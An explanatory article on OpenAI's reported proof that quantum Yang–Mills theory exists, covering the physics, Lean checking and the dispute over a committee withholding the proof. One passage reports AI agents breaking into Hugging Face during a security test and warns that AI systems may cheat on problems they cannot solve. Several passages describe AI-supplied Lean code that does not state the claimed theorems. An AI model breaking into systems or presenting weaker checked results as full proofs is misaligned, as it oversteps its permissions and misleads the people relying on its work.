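# How physicists and the press reacted to OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists

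## What it means to prove that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists

The physicists Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down Yang–Mills theory, a type of field theory, in 1954. The Standard Model, the accepted account of the known particles and every force except gravity, uses it to describe the strong nuclear force, which binds quarks inside protons and neutrons, and the weak nuclear force, which causes some radioactivity. Physicists have calculated with the quantum version of the theory for half a century, and experiments agree with their results. But until 2026, nobody had proved that its equations define a consistent mathematical object in the four dimensions of space and time.

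On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. This version of the theory has only the force-carrying fields and no matter particles such as quarks. Much of the debate that followed depends on what "exists" means, how much of a famous prize problem an existence proof settles, and what a computer check of a proof can certify.

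### Fields and gluons

A field has a value at every point of space and time. Light, for example, consists of waves in the electromagnetic field. In quantum theory, the energy of such waves comes in packets, which physicists treat as particles. These particles are called photons for the electromagnetic field and gluons for the field of the strong force.

Photons carry no electric charge, so they barely affect one another. Gluons do carry the charge on which the strong force acts, called colour (unrelated to visible colour), so they pull on one another. Kronfeld (2012), in *Lattice Gauge Theory and the Origin of Mass*, traces the difference to the symmetry behind each force. The symmetry group of electromagnetism is U(1), whose elements are numbers on a circle and can be multiplied in any order. The strong force has the symmetry group SU(3), which consists of 3×3 matrices whose product can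 change with the order of multiplication.

The whole classical theory fits into one expression. Jaffe and Witten, in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official description of the prize problem, call it the Yang–Mills Lagrangian. Since it already includes the sum over space and time, physicists would usually call it the action, S:

S(A) = (1/4g²) ∫ Tr(F ∧ ∗F), where F = dA + A ∧ A

A is the gluon field. It has one component, a matrix, for each direction of space and time. The term dA measures how the field changes from point to point. The term A ∧ A multiplies the field's components together; it vanishes for electromagnetism, and it is why gluons act on one another. Together the two terms make F, the field strength, which is the counterpart of the electric and magnetic fields. The combination F ∧ ∗F gives the squared size of F at each point, Tr turns the matrices into an ordinary number, and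 the integral adds up the result over all of space and time.

The remaining symbol, g, is the coupling. When g is small, 1/g² is large, so any sizeable F makes the action very large. Weak fields then matter most, and for these A ∧ A is tiny compared with dA, so the gluons barely interact.

### The path integral

A classical field has one history, which solves the field equations. A quantum field has no single history, and physicists calculate its behaviour by averaging over all possible ones. The path integral is the formula for that average:

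⟨O⟩ = (1/Z) ∫ O(A) e^(−S(A)) DA

O is the quantity of interest, for instance the product of the field strengths at two points. The factor e^(−S(A)) is the weight of each field history, so histories with a large action contribute little. DA means that the integral sums over every possible history. Z is the same integral without O, and dividing by it makes the weights add up to one. This version treats time as a fourth direction of space, known as Euclidean or imaginary time, which makes the weights positive, so the formula looks like an average in probability theory.

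A field has values at infinitely many points, so DA would have to be a volume in infinitely many dimensions, where ordinary volume doesn't work. In n dimensions, a cube of side ½ has volume (½)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows, and a cube of side 2 has volume 2ⁿ, which goes to infinity. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for the simplest quantum field. Because the volume does not exist, one cannot multiply it by a weight and has to construct the weighted average as a whole by some other means. This is possible for a free field, meaning one whose waves don't interact, since the average splits into independent bell curves, one for each kind of wave. For gluons, the A ∧ A term makes the waves interact, so the average no longer splits this way.

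Physicists can still calculate with the formula. Where g is small, they expand the answer in powers of g and keep the first few terms. Jaffe and Witten note that the full series diverges in most known examples, so the expansion cannot serve as a definition. Where g is large, physicists replace space and time with a grid and compute the average on a supercomputer. The comparisons with experiment concern quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force with both quarks and gluons, because gluons do not occur in nature without quarks. Jaffe and Witten credit QCD with numerous experimental successes, and Brooks (2026), in *Reality's glue*, a feature in New Scientist, reports similar success for the grid computations. This is good evidence that finer and finer approximations converge to a definite theory, but it comes from a finite number of grids, and a proof has to cover the limit.

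### The lattice and the continuum limit

The grid is also the most natural starting point for a proof. Kenneth Wilson introduced it for the strong force in 1974. A lattice of points a distance a apart fills a finite box of space and time. Each link between neighbouring points has a matrix from SU(3), which records how colour changes as it is carried along the link. Multiplying the four matrices around one of the smallest squares gives a measure of the field strength there. If the product is the identity matrix, the square has no field; the further the product is from the identity, the stronger the field. The lattice action adds up these departures from the identity over all the squares, and for smooth fields it approaches the Yang–Mills action as a shrinks.

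On the lattice, the path integral is well defined. A box with ten points along each of its four directions, and opposite faces joined, has 10,000 points and 40,000 links. The SU(3) matrix on each link takes eight numbers to specify, so the average is an integral over 320,000 variables. This integral is large but ordinary, and it has a finite value because the matrices range over a bounded set. Kronfeld says of such integrals, "Mathematicians would say, 'they exist.'"

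The next step is to take a to zero, which physicists call the continuum limit. Suppose the lightest particle in the theory has mass m. The influence of one point on another then fades over a distance of about 1/m, or 1/(am) steps of the grid. If a halves while m stays the same, that distance spans twice as many steps. The primer *Lattice Gauge Theory* points out that the coupling is the only adjustable number in the lattice calculation, so g has to change with a to keep m the same.

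The rule for choosing it comes from asymptotic freedom, the discovery, made in 1973 by David Gross, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer, that the strong force grows weaker at short distances. To a first approximation, which physicists call one-loop,

1/g² = 2b₀ ln(1/(aΛ)), with b₀ = 11N/(48π²)

N is the size of the matrices, here 3, and Λ is a fixed energy that sets the scale of the theory. In the units physicists use, a length times an energy is a pure number. Kronfeld gives the same b₀ and the same relation, apart from a constant that one can absorb into Λ. More exact versions, such as the one in *The three-loop beta function of SU(N) lattice gauge theories with Wilson fermions*, add correction factors.

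For N = 3, b₀ is about 0.0697. At aΛ = 0.001 the logarithm is 6.91, so 1/g² is about 0.96 and g² about 1.04. Halving the spacing raises the logarithm to 7.60 and lowers g² to about 0.94. The decline is slow, and a grid a thousand times finer than the original still has g² of about 0.52. In the limit g goes to zero, but the gluons still interact, because the lattice coupling measures the strength of the force over a single grid step. A fixed distance, such as the width of a proton, spans more and more steps as the grid gets finer, and the strength over that distance stays the same.

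The approximate formula suggests this, but a limit of this kind can go wrong. Mathematicians have proved that in four dimensions, a simpler theory, in which a single field interacts with itself through its fourth power, loses its interaction in the limit and becomes a free field. Specialists call such a result trivial. The simpler theory lacks asymptotic freedom, which is one reason specialists expected Yang–Mills theory to keep its interaction in the limit.

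The last step is to let the box grow to infinite volume. A proof has to show that the averages converge through both limits, but it needs to show this only for gauge-invariant quantities, which do not depend on how one labels the colours at each point. It may establish only that some sequence of approximations converges, a result known as weak existence, or it may establish the stronger result that the limit is unique.

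### The axioms

Suppose the averages do converge. Someone still has to show that the resulting list of numbers describes a quantum theory. In the 1970s Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader found conditions on Euclidean averages that are enough for this. Douglas and colleagues work with a version by James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe, which has five axioms:

- Analyticity. The averages vary smoothly, in the strong sense that power series describe them, when one varies the functions used to probe the field.
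- Regularity. The averages stay within fixed bounds, which rules out fields that behave too wildly at short distances.
- Euclidean invariance. Shifting, rotating or reflecting the whole of space and time changes nothing. A lattice has preferred directions and breaks this symmetry, so a proof has to recover it in the limit.
- Reflection positivity. Take any quantity that involves only positive times and multiply it by the complex conjugate of its mirror image at negative times. The average of the product is never negative. Without this condition the quantum theory could have negative probabilities.
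- Ergodicity. Averaging a quantity over a very long time gives the same answer as averaging it over all fields. This amounts to saying that there is only one vacuum, or state of lowest energy.

A reconstruction theorem turns averages that meet conditions of this kind into a quantum theory in ordinary time. The theory has a space of quantum states, an energy that is never negative and the symmetries of special relativity. Measurements in it cannot affect each other when no light signal could connect them.

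The axioms define a quantum field theory in general, and the free field satisfies all five. A proof that Yang–Mills theory exists must therefore also show that the theory it constructs is Yang–Mills theory. The official problem text sets separate conditions for this.

### The mass gap and the prize problem

A theory has a mass gap if every excitation of the vacuum has at least some fixed energy Δ > 0. Electromagnetism has no mass gap, because a photon with a long enough wavelength can have arbitrarily little energy. Classical Yang–Mills waves also travel at the speed of light, like massless particles, so nothing in the classical equations suggests a gap. The strong force nevertheless has a short range, which a gap would explain, because in a theory with a gap the influence of one point on another decreases exponentially with distance.

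Computer simulations support the gap, and mathematicians can prove it on a lattice with a very large coupling. But the continuum limit needs a small coupling, and behaviour at large coupling does not reliably predict behaviour at small coupling. Kronfeld gives electromagnetism as an example. On a lattice at strong coupling, it confines its charges as QCD confines quarks, but a phase transition separates that regime from the weakly coupled one, which has the massless photon of the real world.

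Proving existence and the mass gap together is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in Paris on 24 May 2000, with $1 million for each. According to *The Millennium Prize Problems*, by Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles, the aim was to record some of the hardest questions mathematicians were then struggling with. The Yang–Mills problem requires a proof that, for every compact simple gauge group (a family that includes SU(3) but not the U(1) of electromagnetism), a non-trivial quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions and has a mass gap. OpenAI announced a proof of existence and left the mass gap open.

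In 2000 Jaffe and Witten expected the two halves of the problem, existence and the mass gap, to be more closely linked than they turned out to be. A finite box limits how long a wave can be, so the lowest excitation energy can be above zero merely because the box is small. They thought that one would first need to prove a gap that stays above zero however large the box becomes, and that this would presumably make it possible to extend the theory to infinite volume.

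### What Lean checks

OpenAI submitted an informal proof, written for human readers, and a formal proof, written in the language of Lean, a computer program that checks proofs. A formal proof contains definitions, the statement to be proved and a chain of reasoning. Lean accepts it only if each step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from earlier steps or from results already in its library. This check rules out the gaps that a human referee can miss in a long argument, which have made some published proofs wrong.

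Lean cannot check whether a definition means what its name suggests. For example, someone could define "Yang–Mills theory" in Lean as any object that satisfies the five axioms. *Formalization of QFT* describes a Lean proof by Douglas and colleagues that the free field satisfies all five. Under that definition, Lean would certify the sentence "Yang–Mills theory exists", and every step of the proof would be correct, but the theorem would have nothing to do with gluons.

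Their project also ran into subtler versions of the same difficulty. The first release assumed three known theorems without proving them in Lean, and later releases either proved them or avoided them. Anyone reading a Lean proof therefore has to check what it assumes. Their ergodicity axiom also covers a smaller class of quantities than the textbook one and uses a stronger kind of convergence. The paper gives a separate argument, in ordinary mathematics, that the textbook axiom follows.

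A theory as intricate as Yang–Mills has many more definitions to get right. The five physicists to whom OpenAI gave its proof found that the work was in checking these definitions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether it proves the theorem OpenAI announced.

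### How the problem stood before October 2026

*Yang-Mills for probabilists* (Chatterjee, 2018) placed the construction of the four-dimensional theory among the central open problems of mathematical physics. It was also very hard. When Jaffe and Witten wrote their description of the problem, nobody had constructed any non-trivial relativistic quantum field theory in four dimensions.

Michael Douglas, a Harvard physicist who later joined the committee that checked OpenAI's proof, had followed the problem for about twenty years and had written a report on it for the Clay institute. *Formalization of QFT*, which he co-wrote in March 2026, describes substantial earlier progress on the lattice and a revival of interest among mathematicians, who had brought in new methods from the study of random equations. But pure Yang–Mills theory in the continuum was still open even in three dimensions. Work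 in Lean was less advanced. Douglas and his co-authors had dealt with the free field and listed interacting theories in two dimensions among the next milestones.

Few people worked on any of this. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026), a post on a physics blog, explains that most physicists did not know enough mathematics and most mathematicians did not know enough physics. The prestige of a million-dollar problem attracted few others, because it looked too difficult to build a career on and physicists did not urgently need the answer. Their approximations and simulations already worked, and a rigorous proof would matter to them only in the rare dispute where a sceptic would accept nothing less. The post is an outsider's view of this research, but Jaffe and Witten's own case for the problem gives it some support. They dwell on what mathematicians stood to gain from a firm foundation for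 quantum field theory, and discuss physics mostly in terms of future hopes, such as a quantum theory of gravity.

Even after OpenAI announced a solution to another Millennium problem, on the equations of fluid flow, 4gravitons had not expected AI to take on Yang–Mills theory next. This was because the field seemed, from outside, to be full of competing assumptions, not because the problem was difficult. One person might be sure of having solved it and another equally sure that the solution was inadequate, so a successful proof would also have to persuade people that its approach was the right one.

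## 26 October 2026: the announcement and the first responses

When OpenAI announced the Yang–Mills result, mathematicians had been arguing about the company for seven weeks. On 8 September it had published its solution to the Navier–Stokes prize problem, which concerns fluid flow. Diego Córdoba, who had developed the approach behind the proof with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, told Scientific American that they were "a little bit in shock". According to Quanta Magazine, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had solved several closely related problems with the help of AI models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work, but OpenAI denied having seen the work. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the core question was whether researchers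 could safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the companies' push to solve famous problems as a benchmark was harming mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems. It claimed full solutions to 63% of them, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026).

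### Three results at once

The announcement of 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, covered one result each in mathematics, computer science and physics.

The mathematical result is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, it says that when waves come to a focus, the most extreme focusing cannot last, so at a typical moment the waves are much less concentrated than at the worst one. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which limits how small a set can be if it contains a line segment pointing in every direction.

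The computer science result is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns logical formulas with n variables, each either true or false. A computer that tries every combination to find one that makes the formula true needs about 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, every method for a standard class of formulas needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Researchers had assumed this in hundreds of papers to argue that other problems are hard. OpenAI's disproof means that for any c above zero, however small, some method needs no more than about 2^(cn) steps, although turning this into faster software will take a lot more research.

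The physics result came third, and early coverage gave it less space than the others. The summary of *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) began with the Exponential Time Hypothesis and did not name the physics result.

### What OpenAI said it had proved in physics

OpenAI headed the physics part of its announcement "Existence of quantum chromodynamics and completions of the Standard Model", without mentioning pure Yang–Mills theory, the part that bears on the Millennium Prize. *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site The Paper, says OpenAI claimed to have rigorously constructed interacting quantum field theories in four dimensions that contain both gauge fields, which carry forces, and fermions, the particles that make up matter. These include quantum chromodynamics (QCD) and a unified theory that completes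 the Standard Model. The existence of pure Yang–Mills theory was a subproblem. *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (字母榜, 2026), a Chinese technology column, describes the same results as a climb from pure Yang–Mills theory to QCD and then to a grand unified theory, which replaces the Standard Model at very small distances.

Going from pure Yang–Mills theory to QCD adds a difficulty, because the path integral has to average over quark fields as well as gluon fields. Physicists usually average over the quark fields first, which leaves an extra factor in the weight of each gluon history. Quarks also weaken asymptotic freedom. In the one-loop formula for the coupling, n types of quark change b₀ from 11N/(48π²) to (11N − 2n)/(48π²). For N = 3 and the six known types, b₀ falls from about 0.0697 to about 0.0443. It is still positive, so the lattice coupling still goes to zero as the grid gets finer. With 17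 types of quark, b₀ would be negative and the argument would fail.

Physicists suspect that the Standard Model as a whole does fail in this way and has no interacting continuum limit, for two reasons. Besides the strong force, it contains a U(1) force, one of the ingredients of electromagnetism, whose coupling grows as distances shrink. It also contains the Higgs field, which interacts with itself through its fourth power, like the field in the simpler theory that mathematicians have proved trivial. The problem would appear only at distances far too small for experiments to reach, but it matters for a construction, which has to take the grid spacing to zero.

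A completion avoids the problem because it is a larger theory that makes sense at every distance and looks like the Standard Model at the distances physicists can measure. Grand unified theories are natural candidates because they place the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces inside one larger symmetry group, which leaves no separate U(1) force at the shortest distances. Physicists have proposed such theories since the 1970s, but no experiment has confirmed one. A proof that one exists mathematically would not show that it describes nature.

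### The timeline

OpenAI gave dates for all three results, which 张 reports:

| Result | Model's written proof | Lean check finished | Proof public on 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing conjecture | 18 October | 19 October | Yes |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 16 October | 17 October | Yes |
| Quantum field theory | 9 September (pure Yang–Mills), 18 September (QCD) | 16 October | No |

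The model produced its proof for pure Yang–Mills theory one day after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes solution. Going from the written proof to a finished Lean check then took more than five weeks, compared with a day for each of the other two results. One likely reason is that stating the Yang–Mills theorem in Lean requires many definitions.

OpenAI said very little about its method. The physics blog 4gravitons found not much more than a rough timeline. The company had also given few details about its method for the papers of 6 October. Leech and colleagues found that only ten proofs, out of 372 problems, came with the prompts OpenAI had given the model.

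The timeline mattered for credit because Alpöge, whose unpublished work was at the centre of the Navier–Stokes dispute, had also been using AI models to work on Yang–Mills theory, this time with Ethan Sussman. The two had posted their unfinished work online. 4gravitons points out that OpenAI's dates put its result before that posting. But the dates came from OpenAI itself, and when it announced them, it had published nothing on the physics that outsiders could use to check them.

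### The shepherds

OpenAI described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". It said it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to study the manuscripts and turn them into scientific understanding. According to 字母榜, the shepherds' tasks are to understand and verify the proof, explain it in a form people can follow, check which earlier work it draws on, and decide how to release the material.

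The mathematicians OpenAI consulted advised it to publish straight away, as it had on 6 October. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, OpenAI consulted Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis with Francis Zane, and Ryan Williams of MIT. The proof went online at once, with an open letter in which Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams said that their involvement did not certify the result and that it needed careful, independent scrutiny. The physicists advised OpenAI to hold back the physics material, and it did.

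*OpenAI claims new math, computer science and physics results* (Vera, 2026), an AI-edited digest of reports by Al Jazeera and The Verge, quotes OpenAI as saying that the choice of initial shepherds "creates asymmetry of information". The day before, a panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had assembled recommended that AI companies stop giving chosen people first access to results and publish through scholarly repositories instead. The panel's reasons were unequal access, borrowed reputation and biased selection. Its advice applied most directly to the physics, where nobody outside OpenAI except the shepherds could read the proof.

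### The five physicists

David Gross, of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara, chairs the shepherding committee. He shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for discovering asymptotic freedom and is one of the founders of string theory. He has not specialised in rigorous constructions of quantum fields.

Arthur Jaffe and James Glimm helped found constructive quantum field theory in the 1960s and 1970s by constructing interacting quantum fields in two and three dimensions. Jaffe later wrote the official description of the Yang–Mills prize problem with Edward Witten. Michael Douglas, a string theorist, had long studied the problem, and his recent work in the proof assistant Lean was good practice for the checking the committee would have to do.

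Igor Klebanov of Princeton is known for his work on the correspondence between gauge theories and theories of gravity in a higher dimension. Nikita Nekrasov found exact formulas for supersymmetric versions of Yang–Mills theory, which have an extra symmetry that lets physicists calculate some quantities they can't calculate in the ordinary theory. 4gravitons knew of no direct connection between these two and the existence problem. That is fair with respect to rigorous construction, but both have spent much of their careers on closely related theories.

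4gravitons thought it fairly clear that OpenAI went to Gross first because it wanted the approval of someone whom most theoretical physicists regard as a pillar of their community, even if some of them find him arrogant. This is a guess about motives, but it describes the same risk that OpenAI's own panel had called borrowed reputation, and the Navier–Stokes dispute had given the company a reason to want a respected name beside its next claim. The guess is also compatible with OpenAI's stated purpose, which was to have experts explain the result. The group that Gross assembled offered expertise as well as prestige. It included Jaffe, who had helped to write the conditions that a solution must meet and was among the people best placed to say whether a proof met them.

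The committee's first statement, *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, appeared on the website of KITP, Gross's institute. It presented the group as a scientific collaboration to interpret an AI result on QCD and completions of the Standard Model, with the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory as a subproblem. The physicists said they had a responsibility to check the claim carefully before distributing it. A month later, Douglas and colleagues explained that OpenAI had approached them with an important claim they had "neither expected nor solicited", and that they wanted to follow a policy they could apply to anyone.

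### The first ten days

Physicists who wanted to respond to the Yang–Mills result had only OpenAI's description and the names of five colleagues to go on. By contrast, anyone could download the proof of the local smoothing conjecture on the day OpenAI announced it. Alex Iosevich, a mathematician at the University of Rochester and a former student of Sogge's, told Al Jazeera that the news had been "a shock at first" and called the proof a historic development.

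Some people responded to the general direction of events. The blogger Manton Reece spent an hour reading about the three results and admitted that he didn't understand them. In *AI-assisted science*, Reece (2026) was still encouraged by the shepherds, because they suggested to him that scientists would be needed to ask the right questions and make sense of the answers.

字母榜 connected the news with remarks Yang made in 2019, at age 96. The 1954 theory seemed to require a particle with charge but no mass, and nobody had ever seen one. Wolfgang Pauli had reached similar equations earlier and, for that reason, had not published them. Yang recalled that he and Mills published anyway, partly because the theory was so beautiful. He also thought that field theory, which worked remarkably well but still had no precise mathematical description, might one day resolve the difficulty. The column presented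 OpenAI's proof as half an answer to the question Yang had left open.

The blogger behind 4gravitons was surprised by the choice of problem, because part of it was social, in that a solver would have to win over the specialists. The blogger had earlier doubted that AI would take it on, but now wrote, "I'm probably wrong about that, though we don't quite know yet." In the blogger's view, AI had made a famous problem worth trying, because a person no longer had to give up a career to become the right kind of expert. The blogger also warned that an AI system given a problem it cannot solve may cheat, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

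In early November, specialists could not yet say whether they accepted OpenAI's approach, because they had not seen it. The choice of Jaffe and Douglas made them more inclined to accept it, but five people could not settle the question for the whole field.

There were also practical reasons for caution. Vera noted on 27 October that neither Al Jazeera nor The Verge had described independent verification of any of the three results. The release of 6 October suggested what verification might find. Four days later, Leech and colleagues reported that OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and that 14 others had needed repairs, which they considered normal for research at this level. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For Yang–Mills theory, this comparison was the critical check,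 and nobody outside the committee and OpenAI could begin it.

A few people responded without waiting for the committee's tests. By 31 October Christoph Schiller, who writes the physics newsletter Motion Mountain, had rejected the announcement outright in *How to destroy AI credibility with the Yang-Mills millennium problem*, subtitled "And how to reduce the value of an AI company with a press release" (Schiller, 2026). If he expected the proof to fail, he was wrong, because it passed the tests in November.

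In the committee's second progress statement, on 3 November, Douglas and colleagues said they were concentrating on the Lean proof for pure Yang–Mills theory. They were checking that its definitions and its statement of the problem agreed with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the formal proof matched the informal one. The work was "proceeding well", and they hoped to release the Lean proof the following week. They promised a full day's notice before any release and attached a list of the committee's rules and procedures. By then mathematicians were pressing the physicists to publish. On 5 November, Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, on the French site Numerama, that the Lean version would be released before the 1,147-page proof.

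## The dispute over withholding the proof, 26 October to 25 November

The five physicists had been under growing pressure since the day of the announcement, when OpenAI let them decide when to publish the proof. They released it in two stages over the following month.

| Date | What happened | What the public still could not read |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | OpenAI announced the result and left publication to the committee | Everything |
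| 3 November | The committee said it hoped to release the formal proof for pure Yang–Mills theory the following week | Everything |
| 10 November | The committee released that formal proof with its own assessment | The written proof, and the material on QCD and the unified theory |
| 25 November | The committee released the rest, marked as unassessed | Nothing that the committee had |

The committee was responsible for only part of the delay. According to OpenAI, the model wrote its proof for the pure theory on 9 September, 77 days before the public could read it. OpenAI announced nothing for the first 47 of those days.

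### Why the committee held the material

OpenAI presented the shepherds as a change in how it published results, after the hundreds of papers it released on 6 October had overwhelmed mathematicians. *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) reported the new plan on the evening of the announcement. In physics, this meant that five people decided when everyone else could read the proof. According to 4gravitons, they would not release it until they had checked it and written a decent explanation.

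The committee justified its decision by saying that it should check any unsolicited claim before passing it on, whoever had sent it. Douglas and colleagues later called the decision a judgement call with "good arguments on both sides".

A referee would normally treat an unexpected manuscript much the same way. But authors can still show their work to other people while a referee stays silent, and OpenAI had chosen not to show this proof to anyone else. The hold also had no end date at first. Explaining a very long proof can take months, and the committee did not say until 3 November when any of the material would appear.

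### The case for publishing at once

The most prominent critic was the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. According to 4gravitons, the group wanted the committee to release the proof immediately, so that everyone had a fair chance to understand and use it. OpenAI had approached some of the members about joining an external advisory board, and they agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead. AGMAI's members are unpaid and have no power over what a company does.

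AGMAI had already dealt with a similar case in September, when OpenAI announced that it had many new mathematical results but gave no details. The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like, and more than 600 replied. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on the replies, asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. It also restated the old norm that authors should understand their paper's argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it.

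That norm partly supports the committee, because having five physicists study a proof before publication comes closer to the standard than having a company simply post it. But the recommendations also describe how mathematicians normally explain major work, by giving talks and answering colleagues' questions, and during the hold colleagues had no text to ask about. Some of them were very well qualified to read it. Witten had written the official description of the prize problem with Jaffe, and the two now belonged to groups that disagreed about whether other people should see a proposed solution to half of it.

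Researchers who spoke to The Verge made a more practical complaint. *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of the interviews, reports that many of them wanted the whole field to work together on the checking, which would be laborious, and asked why OpenAI had added a barrier by choosing the experts itself. The experts interviewed still thought the results deserved to be taken seriously, and several called them major breakthroughs. The Russian technology site SecurityLab also reported, in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик* (2026), that some mathematicians objected to the closed procedure because of what it meant for independent checking.

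The way OpenAI chose the experts was itself a problem. A journal's editor chooses the referees, and the author usually does not know who they are. OpenAI approached Gross, who then assembled the other four. Peter Woit, a long-standing critic of string theory who writes the blog Not Even Wrong, titled his post on the announcement "Secret Unified Physics Slop", using a common word for careless AI-written text. In a later post, he discussed a conference on AI for physics at KITP, Gross's institute. He called it an OpenAI conference and wrote that its nature was something of a mystery and that he could not find it on a list of forthcoming events.

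A conference is weak evidence that the institute's contact with the company affected the check. Gross helped to found string theory, and Woit had been arguing with string theorists for about twenty years, so Woit was unlikely to take this committee on trust. In its eventual verdict, the committee criticised both the theorem OpenAI had offered and the way the proof credited earlier work, which also counts against the suspicion. The complaint about borrowed reputation is harder to answer, because OpenAI benefited from five respected names from the first day and the public learned of their criticisms only in November.

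### The case for checking first

4gravitons saw some sense in waiting. OpenAI's earlier AI-written papers were poorly written, and a human author would have had to edit them heavily before publication. Even if the mathematics was right, it took expertise in physics to judge whether the proof was about Yang–Mills theory. Still, the blogger found it hard to argue against more transparency. Anthropic had earlier paid the blogger for a guest post, which the blog discloses.

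The October papers show why someone has to compare a theorem with its formal version. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a 12 November post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, explains how to read a claim that a computer has checked a proof. Lean code is important evidence, but when an AI has written it, a reader needs to run some tests before relying on it. For many of the October results, nobody had yet run such tests systematically.

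On the same day theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, quoted the post's finding that of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38, or 13%, had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper offered a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proved only a corollary from the fifth section. OpenAI had supplied some Lean code with each paper and had never said that the code covered the main theorem. But someone who saw a famous conjecture next to a successful Lean check could easily assume that Lean had checked the conjecture.

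The Yang–Mills proof could have caused the same misunderstanding on a larger scale. If OpenAI had posted the code on 26 October, anyone with a suitable computer could have run it, Lean would have accepted it, and newspapers would probably have reported that a machine had confirmed that Yang–Mills theory exists. But the formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was, according to Douglas and colleagues, "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed.

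The check was clearly worth doing, but it could have been done in public. Outsiders counted the 38 mismatches in material that anyone could download, about five weeks after OpenAI released it. Ordinary mistakes also came to light after the release, and by 12 November OpenAI had retracted three of the October papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

The October papers are also the best argument for the committee. Many of them had still not been systematically tested after five weeks in public, whereas the committee had checked its theorem about two weeks after the announcement. A small group that has promised to report may do tedious work that people in a large community leave to someone else. The comparison is loose, because the October release contained 722 papers and the committee had one theorem to check. A proof of half a Millennium problem would also have attracted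 far more volunteers than a typical paper in that release.

### The partial release of 10 November

In its second statement, on 3 November, the committee said the physicists would publish the formal proof once they had confirmed that the proof's definitions and statement of the problem matched the standard ones, without waiting for a full explanation. Douglas and colleagues attached their rules and procedures as a separate document. In the statement itself, they promised regular updates and a full day's notice before releasing anything an AI had produced. The notice let researchers everywhere start reading at the same time, but the committee and OpenAI still had a head start.

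Three days later the blog 4gravitons made a self-described "goofy recommendation" to withhold the paper and release the Lean version for people to work through. The committee had by then settled on nearly the same plan. Releasing the formal proof first was sensible, because it was the part outsiders could test most reliably, and a badly written paper of 1,147 pages was more likely to mislead them.

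The code and the committee's assessment appeared on 10 November, in the week the committee had hoped for. Outsiders could now run the proof, read its definitions and look for hidden assumptions, so the complaint about independent checking no longer applied to the pure theory. But it is hard to learn the ideas behind an argument from Lean code, which does not normally cite the papers they come from. Anyone who wanted to see how the proof drew on earlier work still needed the written version.

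Outsiders also could not examine the claims about QCD and a completion of the Standard Model, which OpenAI had put in the heading of its announcement. Woit returned to this the day after the release in a Not Even Wrong post entitled "The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt", which began with the newly released code and then recalled how much more OpenAI had claimed in October. The committee's caution had made this problem worse, since OpenAI had announced its most ambitious claims on the first day and a month later nobody could yet check them.

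### The Sussman–Alpöge project

Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, by contrast, had put their unfinished work on the existence problem in an online repository that anyone could read, including OpenAI. They labelled the repository an experiment with large language models (AI systems that produce text).

Work published at this stage may contain mistakes and can give competitors ideas, but publishing also brings early criticism and creates a dated public record of the work. 4gravitons accepted from OpenAI's dates that the company "got there first", but OpenAI's record was private. While the committee held the proof, Sussman and Alpöge could not tell whether their approach overlapped with OpenAI's or was still worth finishing.

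This would have been awkward between any two groups, and Alpöge's part in the Navier–Stokes dispute only weeks earlier made it worse. A prompt release of the written proof would have let Alpöge and everyone else compare the arguments for themselves. Outsiders cannot tell how much time the pair lost because of the hold, but AGMAI's point about a fair chance applied to them more directly than to almost anyone.

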